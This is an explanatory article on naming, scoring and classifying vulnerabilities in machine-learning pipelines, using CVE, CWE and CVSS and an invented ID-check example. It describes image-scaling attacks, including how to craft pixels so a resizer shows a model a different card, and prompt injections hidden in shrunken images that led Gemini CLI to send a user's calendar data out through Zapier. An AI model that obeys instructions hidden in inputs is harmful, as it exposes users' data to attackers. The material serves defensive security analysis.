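# Classifying and scoring vulnerabilities in composed machine-learning pipelines, and the limits of CVSS

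## Pipelines, adversarial inputs and the system for naming vulnerabilities

A software vulnerability is a set of conditions that lets someone violate a security policy, whether or not the policy is written down. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) takes this definition from the CERT Coordination Center, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that handles vulnerability reports, along with the center's list of causes: software defects, configuration and design decisions, changes in the environment, and unexpected interactions between systems. Since 1999 the security profession has built up a public system for naming, scoring and tracking vulnerabilities, which handles software defects far better than unexpected interactions between systems.

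Machine-learning systems chain several programs together, which makes them prone to interactions between those programs. In a composed vulnerability, an attacker can sometimes choose the outcome even though each program meets its own specification. To understand why such a vulnerability is hard to name, score or fix, the reader needs to know what the chain contains, how attackers mislead a model, and what happens to an ordinary bug after somebody reports it.

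### What surrounds the model

A machine-learning algorithm adjusts a large set of numbers until they fit a body of data. The adjusted numbers are the model. In use, a model is part of a pipeline, the whole chain of components that an input passes through, from decoding and preprocessing through one or more models to the code or person that acts on the result.

In an invented example, the ID-check pipeline, a company asks new customers to upload a photo of an identity card. One component decodes the file into pixels and another shrinks the picture to the size the model accepts. The model is a classifier, which sorts inputs into categories, and it scores how likely the card is to be genuine. A few lines of code then automatically approve the customer if the score is above a threshold.

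Attackers can target any of these parts. Spring and colleagues list the sensors that collect data, the data processing and the tools that monitor the running system as targets, along with the model. In one of their examples, the attacker tampers with the benchmark data operators use to measure performance. The model then seems to be getting worse when it isn't, and its owner spends time and money retraining it.

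### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is one built or altered to make a model give the result an attacker wants. The standard image example is a stop sign with a few stickers on it, which a self-driving car's classifier misclassifies. Text can be used in a similar way. If an employer uses a language model to rank job applications, an applicant could add a line to a CV, in white letters on a white page, telling the model to put this candidate first. If the model follows that instruction, this is prompt injection, in which someone places text in the data a language model reads and the model treats it as an instruction. MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* traces prompt injection to how the product assembles its prompts, which leaves the model unable to distinguish the developer's directives from material supplied by outsiders. The same list covers the image example in a separate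 entry, CWE-1039.

Researchers call this kind of attack evasion, and call it poisoning if the attacker can also influence the training data. Attacks also differ in how much the attacker has to know about the model. An attacker with full access has a copy of the model and can inspect its parameters. Query access only lets the attacker send inputs and read the outputs, but the literature that Spring and colleagues review shows that this is often enough to carry out an attack. In special cases, attackers can reconstruct a model to machine precision from carefully chosen queries.

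Much of the research restricts the attacker to small changes. If *x* is the original input and *x′* the altered one, the usual condition is ‖*x′* − *x*‖ₚ ≤ ε, where the left side measures the size of the change and ε is a small bound. When *p* is infinity, for instance, no pixel value may change by more than ε. The condition makes the mathematics tractable, but Spring and colleagues doubt that it describes real attackers. Computer permissions are often all or nothing, so someone who can write to a file can usually change all of it. They accept that a limit may be realistic where something enforces it, such as a human guard who would notice a badly defaced sign. Nothing enforces a limit in the ID-check pipeline, since the customer supplies the entire file and no person looks at it.

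A wrong answer from a model harms nobody until something acts on it. If a program for sorting holiday pictures mistakes a forged card in an altered photo for a genuine one, the photo goes into the wrong album. In the ID-check pipeline, the same mistake gets an impostor approved. Spring and colleagues note that machine-learning systems had no vulnerabilities to stickers on stop signs before there were self-driving cars, just as buildings had none to aircraft before aircraft were invented. Similarly, under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), behaviour with no security impact should not count as a vulnerability. Typical impacts are more access for an attacker or less availability of the target.

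### An ordinary bug, from weakness type to patch

Many publicly reported vulnerabilities in AI products stem from weaknesses found in most kinds of software, as MITRE notes, and have little to do with adversarial inputs. One of them is a good example of how the public system for naming vulnerabilities works, because the system handled it well.

Pillow, a Python library for handling images, had a flaw from version 10.3.0 onwards in the code that loads PSD files, Photoshop's format. A specially crafted file could make Pillow write data outside the memory it had set aside for the picture. This kind of mistake, called a buffer overflow, can crash a program and in bad cases let an attacker run code on the machine. If the ID-check pipeline decoded uploads with Pillow and accepted PSD files, a customer could attack it before the picture reached any model.

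**Weakness type.** The non-profit MITRE Corporation runs the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of general types of mistake. MITRE's *About CWE* defines a weakness as a condition in a component that could, in some circumstances, contribute to vulnerabilities. Version 4.20, from April 2026, contains 944 weaknesses in a tree, from very abstract entries down to mistakes specific to one language or technology. The Pillow flaw belongs to CWE-787, "Out-of-bounds Write". The label describes the kind of error, which helps programmers avoid it elsewhere, but it does not identify the affected product.

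The **identifier** comes from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program. A CVE ID identifies one publicly disclosed vulnerability in a product. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign these IDs, each within a stated scope, and many are software suppliers covering their own products. Spring and colleagues counted about 120 CNAs in 2020, and by September 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA put the number above 460. GitHub, the code-hosting company, was the CNA for Pillow and assigned the identifier CVE-2026-25990. The CVE Program's record, *Pillow has an out-of-bounds write when loading PSD images* (2026), appeared on 11 February 2026. It lists the product, the weakness type, the affected versions (10.3.0 up to but not including 12.1.1) and the fixed version (12.1.1). Under the program's rules, a record must include at least one affected product and a vulnerability type or cause,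 and it should include the fixed versions.

US government security rules may tell agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities. According to Spring and colleagues, people usually read "known" as meaning "in the National Vulnerability Database", which takes only entries with a CVE ID. On that reading, such a rule doesn't require an agency to patch a flaw that has no ID.

**Enrichment.** The US standards institute NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD). The database's staff add severity scores, weakness types, product names and other details to CVE records in a uniform machine-readable form, which NIST calls enrichment. They used to try to enrich every record. But submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and the staff could not keep up, even though they enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, more than in any earlier year. Since 15 April 2026, they have prioritized records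 that meet certain criteria and scheduled others for enrichment only if a user's request succeeds (NIST, 2026). NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the CNA has supplied one.

Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks vulnerability reports, recorded a large jump in reports that coincided with Anthropic's announcement on 7 April 2026 of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find vulnerabilities on its own. Epoch AI also warns that the counts depend on reporting habits. For example, the Linux project began assigning thousands of IDs to bug fixes after it became a CNA in February 2024. The CNA's first description now matters more to someone reporting a vulnerability, because NIST may never revise it.

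**Severity.** The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is published by FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams. Its base score runs from 0.0 to 10.0 and is computed from answers, chosen from fixed options, about how an attacker exploits a vulnerability and what it harms. For the Pillow vulnerability, GitHub answered that an attacker needs local access, no privileges and no help from a user, and that the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability is high. This gave a score of 8.6 under CVSS 4.0. Red Hat, which sells products containing Pillow, used the older version 3.1 and answered that the attacker needs only network access and that the damage is low on all three counts, which gave 7.3. GitHub was probably considering a file opened on a user's own machine, and Red Hat a file sent to a server. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-25990* (2026), a page from Spain's national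 cybersecurity institute, lists 8.9 under CVSS 4.0 and 7.5 under the 3.x versions. Scorers therefore disagree even about a plain memory bug, though the disagreement hardly mattered here because all these scores fall in the "high" band.

**Detection.** A scanner looks for vulnerabilities automatically, by matching installed versions against CVE records or by searching code or files for known patterns. Version matching is simple. In an example from Spring and colleagues, a scanner that finds version 2.2.31 of the Apache web server needs only a lookup to report CVE-2017-9788. OSV, an open database that scanners can query, lists eight affected Pillow releases individually in its entry *CVE-2026-25990* (2026). The entry also contains fingerprints of the faulty functions in two source files, so a tool can recognise the code itself.

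Version numbers can still be misleading. *CVE-2026-25990*, a tracker page from the Debian operating system project, marks as fixed a package built on Pillow 11.1.0, one of the eight releases on OSV's list. Debian's maintainers had added the fix to the old version instead of moving to the new one. A scanner that ignored Debian's suffix on the version number would wrongly report the package as vulnerable.

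**Patching.** Security staff distinguish a fix, which removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, from a mitigation, which leaves the code in place and reduces the harm. Upgrading to Pillow 12.1.1 was the fix. Refusing PSD uploads would have been a mitigation, and an easy one for a company that only needs photos of cards. The CVE Program record includes Red Hat's list of packages rebuilt with the fix, including those for vLLM, a program that runs language models, and for PyTorch and TensorFlow, two frameworks for building models. Operators of those products could check the version number to see whether they had the fix.

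The repair was incomplete. Pillow's developers had added checks that a tile of the picture stayed within bounds, but the checks added numbers together in a type too small to hold every possible sum. An attacker could choose tile dimensions so large that the sum wrapped around to a value that passed the checks, according to GCVE's *GHSA-pwv6-vv43-88gr* (2026). The developers rewrote the comparison to avoid the addition and released the result in version 12.2.0. The second flaw received its own identifier, which GitLab's *CVE-2026-42311* (2026) lists with a date of 4 May. The naming system could easily accommodate the incomplete repair, because scanners could look up the new identifier and users could install another upgrade.

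Bugs in machine-learning software go through the same process. In llama.cpp, a program that runs language models on ordinary computers, a malformed model file could make the program reserve too little memory and then write at least 528 bytes of the attacker's data past the end of it. NVD's *CVE-2026-27940 Detail* (2026) lists the weakness types and the fixed release, b8146, and notes that an earlier fix had missed this flaw too.

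### Four levels at which a product can be vulnerable

Pillow and llama.cpp both had faults in their code. Vulnerabilities can also lie in a product's configuration or in a design that many products share. Spring and colleagues distinguish four levels, listed here from the most specific to the most abstract.

| Level | What is vulnerable | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | One installation, because of how somebody set it up | A Linux machine on which any user can overwrite the system's programs |
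| Implementation | The code that a supplier distributes | The out-of-bounds write in Pillow |
| Protocol | An agreed way for devices to exchange information | Flaws in Bluetooth and in TLS, which encrypts web traffic |
| Algorithm | A mathematical procedure that protocols and programs use | Weaknesses in the DES cipher and in MD5, a method for fingerprinting data |

Weaknesses at the two most abstract levels carry down to the levels below. Every protocol that relied on DES inherited its faults, as did every program that implemented one of those protocols. But a configuration mistake stays on the system where it was made. The software on the badly configured Linux machine is sound, and other customers of the same supplier have nothing to repair.

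The public system developed around the implementation level, and CVE IDs remain most closely tied to it. CVE records usually describe what is affected as a range of versions, and a version is a property of distributed code. Individual configuration mistakes, such as wrong file permissions, commonly get no ID. Flaws in protocols do get IDs, which usefully make clear that the standard's designers are responsible for the repair. The system has seldom been used at the algorithm level. Spring and colleagues, writing in 2020, thought that the last such case in conventional computing was probably the practical attack on MD5 in 2008. Yet they place the known weaknesses of machine-learning algorithms at this level, and nobody then had a dependable repair for them.

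The CVE rules are looser than everyday practice, and a CNA can assign an ID before any fix exists. But daily scanning and patching, which made the Pillow flaw so manageable, depend on a vulnerability having a fix and being in known versions of one product.

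## Finding a vulnerability that no single component has

The flaws in Pillow and llama.cpp were each in a particular function, so a developer could rewrite that function and everyone else could install the fixed version. In a composed vulnerability, every component meets its own specification, but the assembled pipeline still lets someone violate a security policy, so there is no single faulty function to rewrite.

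To show that a failure fits this definition, an investigator needs a policy that the pipeline violates and a specification that each component meets. Companies often haven't written down either one. For the ID-check pipeline, both are short enough to state in full.

### The ID-check pipeline in detail

The upload form accepts only photos of 1024×1024 pixels. The resizer reduces each decoded photo to 256×256 by nearest-neighbour sampling, which here copies one pixel from each 4×4 block and ignores the other fifteen. The classifier's score runs from 0 to 1, and the approval code has a threshold of 0.9. The company keeps the full-size photo and the score. Auditors look through some of the stored photos but never see the 256×256 versions, because the program deletes them.

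Company policy allows automatic approval only if the classifier has scored the card in the stored photo above 0.9. The components have these specifications:

| Component | Specification |
|---|---|
| Decoder | Return the pixels that the file encodes |
| Resizer | Return a 256×256 picture made by nearest-neighbour sampling |
| Classifier | Score no more than 1 in 1,000 forged cards above 0.9, measured on ordinary photos |
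| Approval code | Approve if the score is above 0.9, and store the photo and the score |

The resizer reduces the photo from 1024 × 1024 = 1,048,576 pixels to 256 × 256 = 65,536. Because it copies pixels without mixing them, the classifier receives only 65,536 / 1,048,576 = 6.25% of the photo's pixels, all of which the customer controls.

Suppose an impostor has a forged card that the classifier would score at 0.2 and a picture of somebody's genuine card. She photographs the forgery, then uses pixels from the genuine card to replace the 6.25% of pixels that the resizer copies. The resizer returns a clean picture of the genuine card, the classifier scores it at 0.97, and the code approves her. An auditor who opens the stored photo sees the forged card, perhaps with scattered odd dots. Every row of the table still holds, but the approval breaks the policy because the classifier never scored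 the card in the stored photo.

An auditor who does recognise the forgery will probably blame the classifier, because the record shows a forged card with a score of 0.97. Retraining the classifier would waste money, since it correctly classified the image it received. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) notes that image-scaling attacks would succeed even if neural networks were robust against adversarial examples.

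The resizer throws away fifteen pixels out of sixteen because that is how nearest-neighbour sampling works. Some engineers would call this a defect, but some programs need it, for instance to shrink a map whose colours are codes without creating new colours that mean something else. Changing the library would break those programs. The company made a mistake in choosing this resizer for this job, and the definition covers mistakes of that kind.

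Whether a component is at fault depends on its specification. If the resizer's supplier had promised that a person would see the same thing in the original and resized images, the mismatch would be an ordinary bug in the resizer. An investigator who writes a specification after the failure could blame or clear any component, so it is best to use what the supplier published beforehand.

In *Modular Learning Component Attacks*, Zhang, Ji and Wang (2017) secretly altered ready-made modules that turn raw data into features for a classifier. A skin-cancer screening system that used such a module then misdiagnosed the patients the researchers had chosen. This sabotage also works through the assembled system, but here the flaw is in one component. The altered module no longer behaves as documented, and replacing it with a genuine copy would fix the problem.

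### Why checking each component is not enough

A component test usually checks that if the input to component *i* satisfies an assumption *Aᵢ*, the output satisfies a guarantee *Gᵢ* (*Aᵢ* ⇒ *Gᵢ*). Engineers can establish this for every component and still have an insecure pipeline, because they also need each guarantee to imply the next component's assumption (*Gᵢ* ⇒ *Aᵢ₊₁*) and the guarantees together to imply the policy. In the ID-check pipeline, the resizer guarantees that each pixel of the small picture also occurs in the large one. The approval code is safe only if both pictures show the same card, and the resizer's guarantee doesn't imply that.

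Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves with a small example that two safe sets of capabilities can be unsafe when combined. The model consists of capabilities and rules for deriving new capabilities from existing ones. The closure cl(*A*) contains every capability reachable from a starting set *A*, and *A* is safe if cl(*A*) contains nothing forbidden. If the only rule is {*u₁*, *u₂*} → *f*, where *f* is forbidden, then {*u₁*} and {*u₂*} are both safe, because cl({*u₁*}) = {*u₁*} and cl({*u₂*}) = {*u₂*}. Their union is unsafe, because cl({*u₁*, *u₂*}) = {*u₁*, *u₂*, *f*}.

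In the ID-check pipeline, *u₁* could be the ability to give the classifier a different picture from the one in storage, and *u₂* the ability to get an account with a high score alone. The impostor needs both abilities. In a program that sorts holiday photos, *u₁* does little damage, and if the resizer kept the two pictures alike, *u₂* would be the service the company wanted to offer.

If every rule required only one capability, separate checks would be enough, because one member of a combination could reach alone anything the combination could reach. Spera found joint requirements in 42.6% of the records examined, which came from two public benchmarks and showed AI agents using several tools. The figure includes harmless requirements, such as needing both a price and a visa check before booking a flight, so it isn't an estimate of how often combinations are dangerous. Computing the closure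 also requires a list of rules, so somebody must first notice that *u₁* and *u₂* together give *f*.

Security researchers have studied for decades how attackers combine privileges, as Spera acknowledges. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld's *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* shows that two programs can form an insecure system when they run in parallel, even if each meets a condition that several practical tools enforce to keep secrets from influencing public output. Similarly, in safety engineering, Leveson's *STPA Handbook* introduces a method of hazard analysis that allows for accidents in which components interact unsafely although none of them has failed.

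### Two versions of one input

The impostor succeeds because the classifier and the auditors receive different versions of one photo. Researchers call this an image-scaling attack. *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2017) set out three conditions for it. The crafted image must shrink to the attacker's target, look meaningful to a person, and differ in meaning from the target.

*Seeing is Not Believing* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes an automatic way to make such images and tests it on real products. The team made a 672×224 picture of a sheep, which a sample program from the Caffe framework shrank to 224×224 and classified as a white wolf. Baidu's online image service labelled another of their sheep images "Grey Wolf" with a score of 0.94. The attack also worked on services from Microsoft, Aliyun and Tencent. The team didn't know how these companies resized images, but few methods and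 sizes are common, so they could find the right combination by trial and error.

The attacker starts with a source image *S* and a target *T*, and looks for the smallest change Δ that satisfies

‖scale(*S* + Δ) − *T*‖∞ ≤ ε.

The altered image must shrink to something within ε of the target at every pixel, while differing as little as possible from the source. Here ε limits how far the shrunken image may differ from the target, whereas in research on adversarial inputs it usually limits the change to the input.

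Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, explained why small changes can be enough. A resizer computes each output pixel from a window of input pixels and then moves the window along by a fixed step. If the step is longer than the window, the resizer skips some pixels entirely. Let β be the scaling ratio, which sets the step, and σ the width of the window. The share *r* of pixels that count is then bounded by

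*r* ≤ (σₕ σᵥ) / (βₕ βᵥ),

where *h* and *v* stand for the horizontal and vertical directions. The ID-check pipeline has β = 4 and σ = 1 in both, so *r* ≤ 1/16, or 6.25%. A window two pixels wide would raise the bound to 25%. The attacker can lower it by sending a larger image: if the upload form accepted 4096×4096 photos, β would be 16 and only 0.39% of the pixels would count.

It is less certain that the auditors would miss the change. If fifteen pixels of a block have a brightness of 200 and the copied one has 40, the average is 190, which looks much like 200 from a normal distance. Quiring and colleagues asked 36 people what they could see in attack images. At ratios above 5, participants failed to notice the hidden object in most images made for OpenCV and TensorFlow, two libraries often used for resizing in machine learning. The ID-check pipeline's ratio of 4 is slightly below that range,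 but a forged card resembles a genuine one much more than the unrelated objects in the experiment resembled each other, so the stray pixels would stand out less.

When a model reads both images and text, the hidden content can be an instruction. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), from the security company Trail of Bits, describes images that look harmless at full size but show a written prompt injection when a program shrinks them. The company's researchers used these images successfully on Gemini's web interface, Google Assistant on a phone, Vertex AI Studio and other products. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size image but sent the model the small one, so the user, like the ID-check auditors, didn't see what the model received.

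*Chameleon* (2025) later automated the search with a program that adjusts each image according to the target model's replies. The program succeeded in 84.5% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 32.1% for unadjusted images. Steps other than resizing can also create two versions. *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems*, a 2025 Black Hat Europe talk, extends the idea to audio transformations and to dithering, which imitates missing colours with patterns of dots.

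### Program logic that combines model outputs unsafely

A pipeline can also fail when every component receives the same input. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks on deployed machine-learning systems with millions of users. The researchers had full access because the systems belonged to their own organisation (most of the team worked at Microsoft Research). The vulnerabilities they found often came from the way ordinary program code combined the outputs of several models, and making each model more accurate did not fix them.

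They did not publish the code or say how many such cases they found. Accurate models can produce a bad decision when their scores are combined. Suppose the company adds a second model to the ID-check pipeline to catch people who photograph a screen. This model scores whether the photo shows a physical card, and the approval code now approves the customer if the average of the two scores is above 0.9.

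A good forgery might score 0.82 for being genuine and 1.00 for being a physical card. The average is 0.91, so the code approves it, although the original pipeline would have rejected it. Training the second model better would not help, because the forgery is a physical card and 1.00 is the correct score. The fault is in the averaging, which lets a high score on one question offset a low score on another. Requiring both scores to be above 0.9 would have stopped this card. But the code matches its specification, so a tester who only compared the two would miss the fault.

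### Output that the next component acts on without checking

Evtimov and colleagues describe a single concrete issue, which is that models often act on the outputs of other models. If an early model fails to stop an invalid input, the later ones must process data outside the range their designers expected. The system is fully compromised if an attacker chose the input. An input that is merely unusual makes the later models and code behave unpredictably, which gives attackers information that helps them search for better inputs.

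The early model may still meet its specification, because a model's specification is usually an error rate. Suppose a detector at the start of a pipeline wrongly accepts 1 in 1,000 of the photos that show no card. This hardly matters on ordinary traffic, but an attacker who finds one such photo can send it repeatedly, and the code after the detector treats each answer as certain. The specified rate is an average over ordinary customers' photos, so it doesn't limit how often an attacker succeeds.

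In an agent, the next component may be a tool that acts on the world. Trail of Bits connected Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant, to Zapier, a service that links apps. The default configuration approved every tool call without asking the user. When a user uploaded a harmless-looking image, the program shrank it, and the model followed an instruction that appeared in the smaller version. Zapier then sent data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address.

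The resizer and Zapier both worked as intended. Whether the model did is debatable, because a supplier could reasonably promise that its model will ignore instructions inside images. If the supplier has made that promise, the model has a defect. If not, this is a composed vulnerability that combines two versions of an image with a tool that acts on unchecked output. A similar chain occurred in EchoLeak, where an email could cause Microsoft 365 Copilot to leak company data, and such chains can also occur among agent tools and skills that are individually harmless.

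### A procedure for finding composed vulnerabilities

*Learned Systems Security* (Schuster, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) presents a useful method for analyzing databases and similar systems that use machine learning internally to run faster. The method is to identify the learned components and the information flows they add, consider the known attacks on each component, and then "lift" these to attacks on the whole system by working out what an attacker would gain from them there.

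Their study of BAO shows why the context matters. BAO is a component that learns from past database queries how to run new ones quickly. It worked as intended, but users with different access rights shared it, so one user could tell from the speed of a query whether somebody had run it before. Another component, ALEX, stores data in a way that is fast on average but has no worst-case guarantee. The team found inputs that made it use up 16 GB of memory and crash within seconds. In both cases, the designers had relied on assumptions about users that nobody enforced.

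For a pipeline like the ID check, the procedure can have four steps:

1. Draw the data flow, including every copy of the input that goes to storage or to a person.
2. For each component and each person, write down what must be true of the input for the output to be safe to use.
3. Next to each assumption, name the code that rejects an input that violates it. An empty space marks a candidate.
4. For each candidate, ask how an attacker could violate the assumption, follow the wrong output to the end of the pipeline, and name the policy it breaks.

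In the ID-check pipeline, the flow splits after the decoder. One copy of the picture goes to storage and the auditors, and the other goes through the resizer to the classifier. Steps 2 and 3 give this table:

| Component or person | Assumption about the input | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder | The file is a valid image | The decoder's format checks |
| Resizer | Neighbouring pixels are similar, as in a natural photo | Nothing |
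| Classifier | The picture is an ordinary photo of one card | Nothing |
| Approval code | The score belongs to the card in the stored photo | Nothing |
| Auditors | The stored photo shows what the classifier received | Nothing |

The resizer's row comes from Xiao and colleagues, who point out that the designers of scaling algorithms did not expect anyone to manipulate pixels maliciously. The row would look harmless to someone who considered only the resizer, since the worst result is an ugly small picture. In step 4, the investigator follows that picture further. The attacker controls the whole picture, so she can make it a card that scores above 0.9. The code will then approve her while the company stores a different card. Any customer could do this without special access and get an account in a false name.

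The classifier's row leads to a different problem. An attacker could alter the photo so that the classifier misjudges the forged card itself. Replacing the resizer would not fix this, so it needs its own entry in the investigator's notes.

### How the procedure goes wrong

The drawing may leave out a component. Xiao and colleagues examined sample programs for TensorFlow, Caffe and Torch, and found that all of them resized images without explicit instruction from the programmer. They also looked at NVIDIA's self-driving models, which take images of 200×66 pixels. The cameras NVIDIA recommended produced images from 320×240 to 1928×1208, so none matched. Someone who read only the application code of such a system would draw an arrow straight from the camera to the model and miss the resizing step. It is safer to save the exact data that reaches the model and compare it with what went in.

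A correct drawing of the pipeline can still be too vague. Quiring and colleagues read the source code of three libraries and found that they did not all implement "bilinear" scaling the same way. OpenCV and TensorFlow used a window two pixels wide, whatever the scaling ratio. Pillow widened its window with the ratio, so at a ratio of 4 the window would be eight pixels wide and every pixel would be read. In their study, people always spotted the hidden object in images made for Pillow's bilinear scaling. An investigator therefore has to record the library and its version along with the name of the method.

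An attack that works on one component can also have less effect on the system than expected. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes images with hidden instructions that commercial models could read only after the images were shrunk from 512×512 to 64×64. The average success rate across four models was 58.75%. The paper also reports tests of two AI agents browsing web pages that contained the images. The agent that used Gemini-3-Flash noticed the hidden text in 67.67% of 300 cases, but did something that served the attacker in only 12 (4.00%), compared with a baseline of 7 (2.33%).

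The same study shows that success depends heavily on the details of the component attack. When the pictures shrank only to 128×128, average success on the four models fell to 17.68%. The ID-check pipeline has the same scaling ratio of 4, but that success rate doesn't carry over to it. Zhao and colleagues used Lanczos resampling, which computes each new pixel from many original ones, and they needed the hidden text to be unreadable at full size and readable after shrinking. With nearest-neighbour sampling, the impostor can set every pixel of the small picture exactly.

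A low success rate doesn't show that a system is safe. Evtimov and colleagues seldom succeeded at their first attempt, even when they knew every component in detail, but real attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56%. Real attempts resemble each other, so the true figure would probably be lower. Still, the investigator should find out how many attempts the pipeline allows before it locks a customer out.

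Finally, the rows of the table can interact. In *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2021) combined an attack on the resizer with one on the model. They searched for a small adversarial change, rather than a complete second picture, and hid it in the pixels that the resizer favoured. With the same number of queries, they fooled the system with a less visible change than an attack on the model alone would need. The combined attack still benefited from the resizer under four of the five scaling defences they tested, including defences that had stopped the original image-scaling attack. If the ID-check company blocked hidden pictures and then considered the resizer fixed, a customer could still use the resizer to make the classifier easier to attack.

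## Choosing a weakness type from the CWE list

Once an investigator can show that the ID-check pipeline approves impostors, the next step is to name the kind of mistake that makes this possible. CVE records usually give the vulnerability type as a number from the CWE list. The choice of number also affects MITRE's "Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses", which ranks types by how common and how severe they are in CVE records. MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) points out that the ranking is therefore only as accurate as the mapping of CVE records to CWE types.

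The analyst should choose the weakness type that describes the underlying mistake, not the harm it causes. MITRE calls this root-cause mapping. The choice was easy for the Pillow flaw, an out-of-bounds write, because the CWE list has an entry with that name.

The CWE list is a tree with four levels. Pillars, such as "Incorrect Comparison", are the most abstract, followed by Classes, Bases and then Variants, which usually concern one language or technology. MITRE prefers Bases for mapping because they are specific enough to suggest how to detect and prevent the mistake. Each entry also has a mapping status. Analysts may use "allowed" entries freely, should think carefully before using "allowed with review" entries, and should avoid "discouraged" ones. "Prohibited" applies to headings that only group other entries.

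### The entry for adversarial inputs

The obvious candidate for an image that misleads a classifier is CWE-1039, "Inadequate Detection or Handling of Adversarial Input Perturbations in Automated Recognition Mechanism", which dates from March 2018. It applies when a product uses machine learning or another automated mechanism to recognise complex inputs such as images or audio, but fails to detect or handle inputs that someone has "modified or constructed" so that the mechanism detects "a different, incorrect concept" (MITRE, *CWE-1039*).

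Much of this wording fits the ID-check pipeline. The entry describes a failure of "the product", so it can include faults outside the model. It also covers inputs that an attacker constructs as well as ones they modify, so it applies to customers who supply a whole file, even though "perturbations" in the name suggests small changes.

Whether the classification involved an "incorrect concept" depends on where the recognition mechanism begins, and the CWE-1039 entry has no rule for deciding that. The resizer turned a photo of a forgery into a picture of a genuine card, which the classifier scored as genuine. If the mechanism is the classifier alone, it made no error and CWE-1039 does not apply. If the mechanism includes the resizer, it recognised a forgery as a genuine card, which matches the description exactly.

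CWE-1039 has two parents, both Pillars. CWE-693, "Protection Mechanism Failure", fits any pipeline that uses a model as a safeguard, as the ID check does. CWE-697, "Incorrect Comparison", fits less well. A classifier in effect compares a picture with what it learned in training, and an adversarial input spoils that comparison. But in the ID check, the classifier made that comparison correctly, and the pipeline never compared the small picture with the stored one. MITRE is also unsure where the entry belongs, and notes on its page that it might fit beside CWE-704, which covers incorrect type conversion.

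CWE-1039 is a Class with no Bases below it, so analysts can't choose anything more specific. A sticker on a stop sign, a voice command hidden in a song and a fake face at a login screen all get the same number, although their fixes may have little in common. MITRE therefore marks the entry "allowed with review". In the accompanying comment, MITRE acknowledges that this part of the tree lacks detail, perhaps because the security community has done little research on classifying such weaknesses. It advises analysts to look for the original mistake first, and to use CWE-1039 if they find nothing better.

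For pipelines, it also matters whether CWE labels a weakness as primary, meaning it exists independently of other weaknesses, or resultant, meaning another weakness brings it about. MITRE labels CWE-1039 as primary, explaining that it "does not depend on other weaknesses" and results from "choices made during optimization". But according to the same page, the consequences "depend on how the application applies or integrates the affected algorithm".

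For many attacks, these statements are compatible. A classifier that misreads a stop sign with stickers on it will misread it in any application, and the application determines only how much harm results. Similarly, a missing bounds check is a weakness even in a function that no attacker can reach.

The ID-check failure is different because it depends on the resizer as well as the model. If the resizer gave every pixel equal weight, the impostor's photo would shrink to a picture that mostly shows the forgery, and the same classifier would probably reject it. No choice made during training caused the failure. The combined attack by Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz is an intermediate case, because it exploits the classifier's errors and the resizer makes the attack easier.

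The sentence's wording looks adapted from a template, so MITRE may not have meant it as a considered claim about machine learning. In a copy of the CWE data on Hugging Face, an entry about processors that optimise away security checks has a nearly identical explanation, except that it refers to choices made by the processor.

### Three vulnerabilities filed under CWE-1039

CNAs have seldom used CWE-1039. In mid-2026, more than eight years after the entry appeared, cve.yack.one's *CWE-1039*, part of an index of CVE records, listed three vulnerabilities. GCVE's *CWE-1039*, a page from a European vulnerability database, contains the full records.

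CVE-2025-26644 is the best fit for CWE-1039. It concerns Windows Hello, which lets people sign in to a computer with their face or fingerprint. Microsoft published the record in April 2025 with a CVSS 3.1 score of 5.1 (medium). It rated the attack as complex, requiring local access but no privileges, with a high impact on integrity and none on confidentiality or availability. CWE-1039 covers a system that recognises people and accepts a false input, and the only observed example on MITRE's page is a biometric login.

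Even so, a developer of another face-recognition system couldn't learn from the record what to avoid. Its description consists almost entirely of the weakness type's name and the statement that an attacker can "perform spoofing locally". The fault might have been in the model, the camera's driver, or the code that decided which camera to trust. The record does list eleven affected editions of Windows and the build number that fixes each, so Microsoft could repair the problem with an ordinary update.

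CVE-2023-20071 is a poor fit for CWE-1039. It affects Snort, a program in several Cisco products that inspects network traffic for attacks. According to Cisco's record, a flaw in the module for FTP, a file-transfer protocol, let an attacker send crafted traffic that escaped inspection. Cisco scored it 5.8. Nothing in the record indicates that a model was involved. The classification is still defensible, because CWE-1039 covers mechanisms "such as" machine learning and its description includes automated cyber defence.

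If the module read FTP commands differently from the server behind it, a better type would be CWE-436, "Interpretation Conflict". This general entry covers a product that acts wrongly because it handles an input differently from another product. In the usual example, a web proxy and a server place the boundary between requests differently, so an attacker can hide a second request inside the first.

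The third record, CVE-2025-3578, concerns AiDex. A malicious user could list other people's credentials and create or modify accounts by manipulating the text sent to the product's chatbot. INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, assigned the ID in April 2025 and scored the vulnerability 9.3 (critical) under CVSS 4.0. The description refers to an authenticated user, but INCIBE scored the attack as requiring no privileges, which seems inconsistent.

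INCIBE had some reason to choose CWE-1039. MITRE had revised its description twelve days earlier, and the revised text gives "jailbreaking" a chatbot as an example and calls it prompt injection. But the CWE list already had a more specific entry for prompt injection, CWE-1427. A chatbot that can disclose one user's credentials to another also has an access-control problem, which "Missing Authorization" (CWE-862) describes more directly than a weakness type about recognition does.

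### The AI/ML view and its four specific entries

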